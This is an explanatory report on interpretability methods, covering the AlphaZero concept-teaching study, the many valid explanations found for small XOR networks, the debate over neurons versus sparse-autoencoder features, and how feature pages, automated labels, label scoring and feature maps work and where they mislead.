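Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of a worse line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The direction represents something that the preferred line has more of at every step. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids. To make it less likely that one direction mixed several concepts, the researchers favoured directions with few non-zero entries and compared each preferred line with several worse ones. They took positions from games in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find concepts it had learned late in training.

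Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. For each concept, they used a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training this way improved the earlier versions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering by this test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

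A second filter checked for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of the directions left after the first filter. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters. Passing the novelty filter means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some human players may still know it.

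Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
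|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, those counts and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

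A bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the student networks were also trained on random positions for comparison. Half an hour with AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions might have helped the grandmasters just as much, by encouraging them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. Puzzle difficulty also varied, and with only four puzzles per concept, one or two easy ones could explain a higher score. The player who began with no correct answers gained the most, which would also be expected if the first score was partly bad luck. The study is best read as a proof of concept, which is how the researchers present it.

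In one example of what the players were trying to learn, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 and called the key idea useful but "not natural".

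Schut and colleagues had trouble saying exactly what these positions had in common. They drew a graph linking the concept to named concepts, such as White's control of space, but warned that any short label would oversimplify it. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned it from examples and worked solutions, without a label. A feature page might teach the same way, by asking readers to predict the next example before showing it.

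The study gives some evidence that people can learn machine concepts they don't already have. It provides little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien to people, because the researchers taught only concepts that another network had learned, and only to some of the best-prepared people in the world.

### When several accounts pass the same tests

Familiar concepts can mislead too. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each on or off, and its activity is 0.1 when both are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. A researcher who counts activity above 0.3 as "active" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is on, while one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will conclude that it detects whether both are on, and each label will fit every observation.

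Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many such accounts there are for a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

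The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and found 85. They then assigned logical steps to the neurons in each circuit, allowing only assignments consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 536 valid assignments on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers intervened on them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

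As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can make this count for a large language model, so realistic training may still narrow the options. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who believes it does should demonstrate it.

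Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. They argue that a network has a single "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its own internal computation, and that it would be a miracle if a researcher's explanation correctly predicted the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions but was far from the ur-explanation. The XOR results are a problem for this argument, since thousands of incompatible accounts passed strict tests. But some of the conflicts come from leaving out detail. The neuron in the example has three levels of activity, and a researcher who kept all three would say that it counts how many inputs are on. Both earlier labels are rough versions of that account. Adding detail can settle such disputes, but it makes the explanation longer and may not settle which of several circuits matters.

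Two conflicting accounts may both have passed their tests. To choose between them, a reader can look for an input or an intervention on which they predict different results, and try it. Until then, the safest conclusions are the ones that both accounts support. If the accounts agree on everything the reader needs to predict or control, the choice between them may not matter, a pragmatic position that Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable. An auditor has more reason to worry, because accounts that agree on all the tested inputs may disagree on the rare one that causes harm. Choosing the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

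When many explanations are valid, it is also harder to notice that the model uses a concept people lack. If thousands of explanations fit and one uses familiar terms, a researcher is likely to find that one and stop looking. An explanation that makes sense is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the concepts in it.

### Telling a missing concept from a poor label

A label may predict a component's activity badly because the label is wrong or because people lack the concept the component represents. Suppose a feature labeled "legal text" is active only on clauses about ending a contract. The label's mistakes follow a pattern, and a lawyer who saw the examples could quickly correct it. When people lack the concept, each new wording tends to fix some mistakes and introduce others, until the label becomes a list of exceptions.

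The AlphaZero study suggests that instead of rewriting the label again, researchers should hide it, show people examples on which the component is active and inactive, and ask them to sort new ones. A second group should study examples from an unrelated component before sorting, which provides the control that the grandmaster study lacked. Researchers should also train another model on the same examples and check whether changing the component's activity has a consistent effect on the output.

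| What happens | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People sort new examples correctly and agree on a description | The label was poor | Rewrite it |
| People sort correctly but cannot describe what they are looking for | They have learned a concept that has no ready word | Give it a new name and teach it with examples |
| People fail, another model succeeds, and changing the component has a consistent effect | People may lack the concept | Try specialists, more examples and guided practice |
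| People and the other model both fail, or the effect is inconsistent | The component may not stand for a single concept | Split it, or look for a different component |

Only the third outcome is evidence of an alien concept, and it is weak evidence, because the other model may have succeeded by using a superficial cue, such as punctuation, that people ignored because they were looking for meaning. Specialists are worth trying early because a concept that baffles a general reader may be routine in chemistry or law. If they fail too, the tool should show the component as unexplained, since a plausible label would hide the gap from the people who most need to know about it.

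## Showing what one component does

Anyone who builds a page about a single component must first decide whether a component is one of the model's own neurons or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Most tools of the past few years show features, but an October 2026 essay reopened the question.

### Neurons or features

Researchers turned to features because neurons seemed unreadable. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly easier to interpret. They also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

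Features have drawbacks too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that nobody can interpret the part of an activation that a dictionary leaves out. Training the dictionary may also split one concept between several features, or let a specific feature take over cases that a general one should cover. Using features to follow a model through its training also takes extra computation, while its neurons are available at every stage.

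Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve-detecting circuit at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, thinks the field misread its early evidence against neurons as interpretable units. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returns to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with a famous neuron that was active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now attributes this to a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same.

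A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign is a "neuron pole". The essay estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" as well, and later the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. He calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as one job that was extended, though someone who had not followed the neuron through training might reasonably count two.

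The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write labels for them. Using only the label, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back the strong activity that the judge had predicted from the label, this undid 73% of the repairable damage.

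Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research lab Transluce, had already shown that a small set of neurons can explain a simple behaviour. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chose the right verb after phrases such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers". They kept the most influential neurons working normally and fixed the rest at their average activity. About 200 working neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had measured the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with features. So some of the advantage features had in such studies came from an unfair comparison.

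It is unclear whether this makes complex behaviour understandable. *Media Monitor* lists several sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), is the most specific reply. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. At 30 seconds per neuron, reading about the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token would take more than a working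 year.

The team also found that Goodfire's sparsity figure excludes one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 8%.

The choice of unit is therefore unlikely to determine whether a person can understand a model, and either kind of unit needs much the same page. One advantage of neurons is that a page about one describes the model directly, with no dictionary in between. Neurons also have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

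### Reading a feature page

Neuronpedia hosts feature pages for dictionaries from many groups, including OpenAI, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Layouts vary, but the reader usually starts with the texts on which the feature was most active, with the active tokens highlighted. In an example from EleutherAI, a research group that published a labelling method in 2024, the highlighted phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A reader can quickly see that these are idioms. But the feature may also be active on other kinds of text, which could appear just below the list's cut-off. The list also doesn't show how the model uses the feature.

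Samples from lower ranges of activity help with the first problem. Cammarata describes a neuron that is most active on the Titanic and more weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. A reader who saw only the top examples would think it was about one ship. But EleutherAI found that weak activity tends to be less related to what a feature seems to stand for, so unrelated examples at the bottom of the range don't prove that the feature is polysemantic.

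The activity histogram shows how often each level of activity occurs, and so how much the top examples leave out. If a feature was active 10,000 times in a sample, the top 20 examples cover 0.2% of those occasions. But counting occasions can exaggerate the importance of weak activity. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activity is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A histogram cannot show which activity levels matter for a particular feature, so a researcher has to remove the weak activity and measure what changes.

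Next come the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. For feature $i$ with direction $d_i$, the page computes a score for every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$s_i(t) = u_t \cdot d_i$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector that the unembedding step uses to score token $t$. The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This is the logit lens applied to one feature's direction instead of a whole activation.

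The list of tokens a feature promotes can explain a feature whose example texts make no sense. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on a mixture of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. Its most promoted tokens were "her", "she" and "herself", so it apparently prepares the model to write a female pronoun. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, the Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's automatic label describes only when it is active and does not include "John".

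These scores cover only the feature's direct effect on the output. If a feature instead works through later layers, its list of promoted tokens can be meaningless. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose promoted tokens have nothing to do with the number 8, even though "8" came right after the token where the feature was most active in every example text. A page that also lists these following tokens would reveal the pattern, but only steering can show that the feature causes the prediction.

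Many pages also link to related features, often those with the most similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

These links can reveal that one concept has been split across features. *DECODE* (2026) describes two features that might each be active on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Each feature's page would look sensible alone, and a reader would have to compare the pages to notice that there is no clear distinction between the features. But the model may not use two features with similar directions in the same way, because they may be active in different contexts.

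### How a language model writes a label

The label is the part that most people read, and often the only part. A language model usually writes it, in roughly these steps:

1. Run the model under study over a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Choose example texts. A protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the strongest, plus five from each quarter of the activity range.
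3. Mark the active tokens in each text.
4. Give the marked texts to a second language model and ask for a one-sentence description.
5. Test the description on texts that the second model has not seen.

Giving the labelling model more information in step 4 does not always help. EleutherAI tried adding activity values and promoted tokens, and asking the model to reason step by step. Scores did not improve significantly, and the model tended to overthink and produce vague labels. Lin had more success with a narrower change for Neuronpedia. He gives the model the promoted tokens and the tokens that follow the active ones, asks for a pattern in each list, and forbids padding such as "tokens related to". One feature, which the old method described as a mix of locations, political words and code, was relabelled "cities". The feature that is active before the number 8 was relabelled "say 8". Lin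 warns that the method may miss subtle patterns across longer texts.

Newer systems let the labelling model run experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the model proposes a hypothesis about a component, writes some prompts that should activate it and some that shouldn't, and checks whether they do. Tigges and colleagues used agents to produce labels for neurons. The labels were good enough that a model could use them to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This is a demanding test of whether a label identifies something that activates a neuron, but it doesn't check whether other things activate it too.

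### Scoring a label

The older scoring method is simulation. A language model reads only the label and a text, and predicts the feature's activity at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In "please don't stop at the bus stop", its activity might be 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on every other word. Given the label "the word *stop*", the simulator would predict 8 on both. The correlation is 0.65, so the label scores lower because it is too broad. But most texts don't contain a "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, and on those the label would score 1.

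The alternative is to sort whole texts, which EleutherAI calls detection. A judge model reads the label and decides for each text whether the feature is active in it. Two numbers then describe the result:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{active texts marked}}{\text{all texts marked}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{active texts marked}}{\text{all active texts}}$$

Suppose the test has 50 texts in which the feature is active, 20 with "don't stop" and 30 with "won't stop", and 50 in which it is inactive. The inactive texts are either random ones without the word "stop", or near misses such as "the bus stop". A judge that applied each label perfectly would get these results:

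| Label | Inactive texts | Active texts marked | Inactive texts marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | Random | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 40% |
| "stop" after "don't" | Near misses | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 40% |
| "stop" | Random | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" | Near misses | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 100% |

The first label has perfect precision but poor recall: everything it picks out is right, but it misses all 30 texts with "won't". The second label is too broad, which testing on random texts cannot show. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy on random text, so that figure is weak evidence about whether their labels are too broad. The *Massive Activations* protocol adds a harder set of inactive texts, in which a feature with a similar direction is active instead.

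A single accuracy figure can also mislead if the numbers of active and inactive texts differ. EleutherAI used 50 active texts and 20 inactive ones for each feature, so a judge that always answered "active" would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts, on which that judge would score 50%.

Neither method works well for a feature that is best described by its effects. The label "promotes female pronouns" doesn't help people guess which prepositions will activate the feature in Pythia. EleutherAI's later paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduces intervention scoring, which changes the feature's activity and tests whether the effect can be interpreted. Intervention scoring accounts for features that the other methods miss.

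### The illusion created by top examples

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google reported an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron often shared an obvious theme. When the researchers used a different dataset, the same neuron could show a different theme that was just as obvious. The illusion also occurred with directions that combined several neurons, so switching from neurons to features does not by itself prevent it. Shone and Dunlap list the finding among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

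The illusion arises because any collection covers only a small part of what people write. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may all come from a group that the model represents similarly, and such sentences tend to be about similar things. The top ten will then look alike even if the neuron responds to something much broader. In another collection, the top ten will be different sentences with a different theme.

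Sampling the full range of activity exposes part of the problem. Suppose a reader takes five texts from each tenth of the range, and the theme of the top examples appears only in the top tenth. The label then fits 5 of the 50 texts, a recall of 10%, even though it fit every example on the first screen. EleutherAI tested this on GPT-2 and found that labels written from the top examples alone did worse than labels written from a sample of the full range, partly, the group notes, because the test texts also came from the full range. If strong activity accounts for most of a component's effect, as Tigges and colleagues found, a label that fits only the top examples may still describe most of that effect. A page should therefore report a separate score for each part of the range, so readers can judge a label by the part they care about.

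Examples from one collection of texts cannot show what a feature does on texts that the collection lacks. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about Goodfire's results and suggests testing labels on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such tests matter most to auditors. Each feature page should at least name the collection its examples come from.

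### How far to trust a label

Model judges seem to apply labels much as people do. *C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human annotators and found that it matched them 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably more informative, because a high match rate is easy to reach if most of the answers are the same. Both figures concern only the judging, since a judge and a person can agree completely about where a label applies even when the label is wrong.

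The scores are less stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to choices made in the labelling pipeline, so scores from two projects are hard to compare. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which could let a judge score well without using the label. An easy check is to give the judge a label from another feature, as EleutherAI did, and see how far the score drops. If it barely drops, the judge is relying on the texts rather than the label.

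Labels can also score highly without distinguishing features from one another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines cases where one description fits many features. A researcher who searches a dictionary for "legal text" may get dozens of pages with the same label and nothing to show how they differ. The opposite problem occurs when a component has several jobs but only one label. According to *NeuronScope* (2026), using a single description for such a neuron produces vague generalisations. Scoring labels one at a time doesn't detect collisions or arbitrary splits. To check for them, a tool could give the judge texts from two neighbouring features and ask which label belongs to which text. If the judge can't tell, the page should show the two features together.

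The most serious finding, which *Descriptive Collision* cites from earlier work, is that labels scored about as well for sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights as for those trained on trained transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so it can contain a feature that is active only on "stop" and earns an accurate label. A good score therefore shows that the label fits the feature's activity, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it. This matters most for simple labels about particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) notes that researchers have shown that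 features are interpretable mainly on easily identified text patterns, which leaves open whether features capture higher-level behaviour. Before relying on a label, a researcher should compare its score with scores from a randomly initialised copy of the model, then change the feature's activity and check that the output changes as the label predicts.

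## Finding the relevant components among millions

A feature page only helps someone who has found the right feature. A reader can look for it by searching the labels, running a prompt to see which features become active, starting from a feature they already know, or browsing a map. The best method depends on what the reader starts with.

### Starting from a word, a text or a feature

When the reader can name the concept, searching the labels is the quickest way to find relevant features. An embedding model turns the query and every label into vectors, with similar vectors for similar meanings, and the tool lists the labels closest to the query. A search for "car" can therefore find a feature labelled "vehicles". But a word with several meanings can return results for the wrong one. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and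 colleagues (2025) searched for "fox" across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and repeatedly got results about Fox News.

Even a correct label can spoil the search, because most labels describe what activates a feature and not what it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features score highly as both, so someone who wants to steer a model may find a feature that detects the concept but doesn't produce it. Steering worked two to three times better after the researchers filtered out features with little effect on the output.

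Example texts can replace labels in the search for relevant features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active, then checked how well a high share predicted each tag. Features chosen this way steered Gemma 2 9B better than random features, even when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels. However, random features are a weak comparison, and the experiment doesn't show that examples beat a careful label search. The method also needs tagged texts, and people leave out tags that apply.

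Running a prompt suits someone who wants to explain a particular answer. It doesn't depend on labels, but it returns a lot. At nearly 300 active features per token, as in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 20-token prompt produces almost 6,000 entries to rank. Ranking them by activity alone can fill the top of the list with features that are active on almost any text. A contrast helps, as Baker (2026) shows in *ESSI* for an image generator. Baker scores feature $i$ by comparing its average activity $\mu_i$ on image regions that show the concept with its activity on regions that show other things:

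$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{concept})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{concept})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{other})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{other})}$$

A feature that accounts for 5% of all activity both on horses and elsewhere scores zero. One that accounts for 2% on horses and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.019, so it ranks higher. For text, the reader could compare prompts that contain the concept with similar prompts that don't. But the two sets may also differ in something else, such as length or tone, and the top feature may track that instead of the concept.

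A reader who has found one good feature can search for others with similar directions or others active on the same tokens. These searches can find relevant features whose labels the reader would never have guessed, but they rarely lead far from the starting point. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) object that such searches depend on a query, so they do little for someone who doesn't yet know what features are there and needs a map of them.

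### Making a map

A map of features starts with a vector for each feature. Yan and colleagues use the feature's direction in activation space. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a 3,072-number embedding of the feature's label, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler also embed the labels. Features that are close together on the map have similar directions in the model if the map was built from directions, but similar descriptions if it was built from labels. On a label map, a mislabelled feature therefore appears among features that match its wrong label, which makes the error hard to notice.

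Next, a projection reduces the vectors to two dimensions. Most feature maps use a method called UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 in ConceptViz) and arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together where possible.

ConceptViz then forms clusters by starting with every feature on its own and repeatedly merging the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. It keeps the results at 10, 30 and 90 clusters, so that users see finer groups as they zoom in. To name a cluster $c$, it scores each word $t$ in the cluster's labels:

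$$\text{score}(t,c) = \frac{\text{uses of } t \text{ in } c}{\text{all words in } c} \times \log\frac{\text{number of clusters}}{\text{clusters containing } t}$$

The five highest-scoring words become the cluster's name. With ten clusters, a word that makes up 5% of one cluster's text and appears in no other scores about 0.115, while a word that appears in all ten scores zero, however common it is. The names therefore show what distinguishes a cluster from the others, which may not be what most of its features are about. The clusters are also large. ConceptViz has 16,384 features per layer, so even at the finest level a cluster averages 182 features, which would take an hour and a half to read at 30 seconds each.

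### What the map distorts

Flattening a feature collection into two dimensions causes the same problems as flattening the globe. In *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2017) describe one projection that creates false neighbours by putting Washington next to Antananarivo, in Madagascar, and another that creates missing neighbours by putting Alaska far from Russia. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) therefore gives users two things to check: whether the patterns they see are real, and whether the data contain patterns they cannot see.

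Clusters can look much more distinct than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved this in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* for t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP. t-SNE starts by calculating how strongly each point $i$ counts each other point $j$ as a neighbour:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so the map stays the same. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can draw the same picture.

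This proof doesn't cover UMAP, but UMAP has a similar weakness. It works from links between near neighbours, which give little information about how far apart two distant groups should be. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude that both methods are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging the distance between clusters or their density. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and found that people often use the methods for these unsuitable tasks. Of those papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection. Li and colleagues justified their choice of UMAP partly by saying that it preserves global structure.

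*Ptolemy* (2026), which presents a UMAP map of data analyses, sensibly advises treating points that are far apart as probably unrelated, but not treating a point twice as far away as twice as unrelated. A point's position to the left, right, top or bottom of the map has no meaning. A cluster's shape may also be due to chance, since *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that UMAP can produce different maps from the same data and settings.

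Outliers matter to an auditor looking for something unusual, but a t-SNE map can hide them. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. It is therefore safer to use the original vectors to calculate how isolated a feature is than to look for isolated points on the map.

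### Letting the reader check it

One remedy is to colour the map by true distance. When the user points at an item, every other item takes a colour that shows how far it was from that item before the projection. The user can then spot false neighbours, which appear near the pointer but were originally far away, and missing neighbours, which were originally close but appear elsewhere on the map.

Heulot and colleagues tested this on 24 data analysts, using eight small datasets of 128 to 365 items. The analysts judged whether a point was an outlier, whether two groups belonged to the same cluster, whether a point had the wrong class label, and how many clusters there were. With colouring, they were 16% more accurate on outliers and wrong labels and 35% more accurate on whether two groups belonged together, rising to 74% on the hard versions of that question. Colouring did not help them count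 clusters, because they had to remember what they saw at each point. With colouring, they also took about twice as long on most tasks and three times as long to count clusters. They always used the plain map first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The analysts were right more often with colouring, but no more confident. People evidently don't notice when a plain map is misleading them, so a tool should show the true distances without being asked. It could list a feature's nearest neighbours in the original space whenever someone selects that feature.

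Yan and colleagues put a second diagram beside the map. It covers the original vectors with overlapping balls of a chosen radius. Each ball becomes a dot, and a line joins two dots if their balls share a feature. By default, the tool shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features. One ball contained three features about music albums. Two of them were each other's nearest neighbours, but the UMAP map had distorted the distance between them. The diagram can also mislead, because a chain of overlapping balls can connect very different features. The researchers followed one chain from mathematics to computer science, but a long enough chain might connect almost any two topics.

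### From a query to a tested feature

ConceptViz combines search, a map and experiments in three stages called identification, interpretation and validation. It covers the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, each with its own dictionary.

In the first stage, the user types a concept, and GPT-4o suggests a more precise wording. The tool then finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 labels closest to the query across all layers. For each of these three sets, it ranks the layers by how many labels they supply, then averages each layer's three ranks. In the second stage, the user opens the map for a promising layer, where a red pin marks the query and colour marks the matching features. Selecting a feature opens a chart that ranks its example texts by activity and by similarity to the label. A text that ranks high on activity but low on similarity suggests that the label is incomplete. In the third stage, the user tries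 the feature on new text and uses it to steer the model.

In one of two usage scenarios, an expert searched for "plant", accepted a longer query about cultivation and agriculture, and found a layer 4 feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart showed that the feature also activated strongly on a text in which "plant" meant a factory, so it responded to the word as well as to vegetation. Raising its activity made a story about a garden mention more plants. In the other scenario, an expert found a superhero feature, then asked which other features were active on names such as Batman. One result had no clear meaning. Another was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules, and the expert concluded that it stood for characters from entertainment franchises.

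Li and colleagues also tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had taken part in language model research and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. One student complained that the map didn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones well enough. The study reported ratings and comments, not success rates or times, and had no comparison tool. These students liked ConceptViz, but they might have found the same features with a plain search box.

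### Starting from a list or from mistakes

In Yan and colleagues' tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, the user loads a list of concepts sorted into categories. The tool retrieves every feature whose label has a similarity above 0.5 to one of the concepts, and a bar chart shows how many concepts it found in each layer. The user then picks a layer and selects categories to compare, and the tool highlights their features on the map and in the ball diagram.

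The researchers tried the tool on about 65,000 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a list of 1,448 everyday concepts and another of 1,683 academic subjects. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in the first layer and more clearly separated in the last. One ball, on the border between food and animals, contained sugar, honey and bee. These findings come from the researchers' own explorations, and they did not test the tool on users.

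Searching from a list suits an auditor who has to check for known hazards, because the search can be repeated and shows which items returned nothing. But an empty result may only mean that the labels use different words, and the search will miss any hazard that isn't on the list.

For a model that sorts texts into categories, users can also start from its mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer. The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science/technology, and its dictionary has 6,144 features. A user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology articles for business ones selects that error. For each feature, the tool calculates what percentage of the articles that activate it have that error, then lists the features with the highest percentages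 first. The user can then read example texts for a feature, try new ones, and see how the model's predictions vary with the feature's activity.

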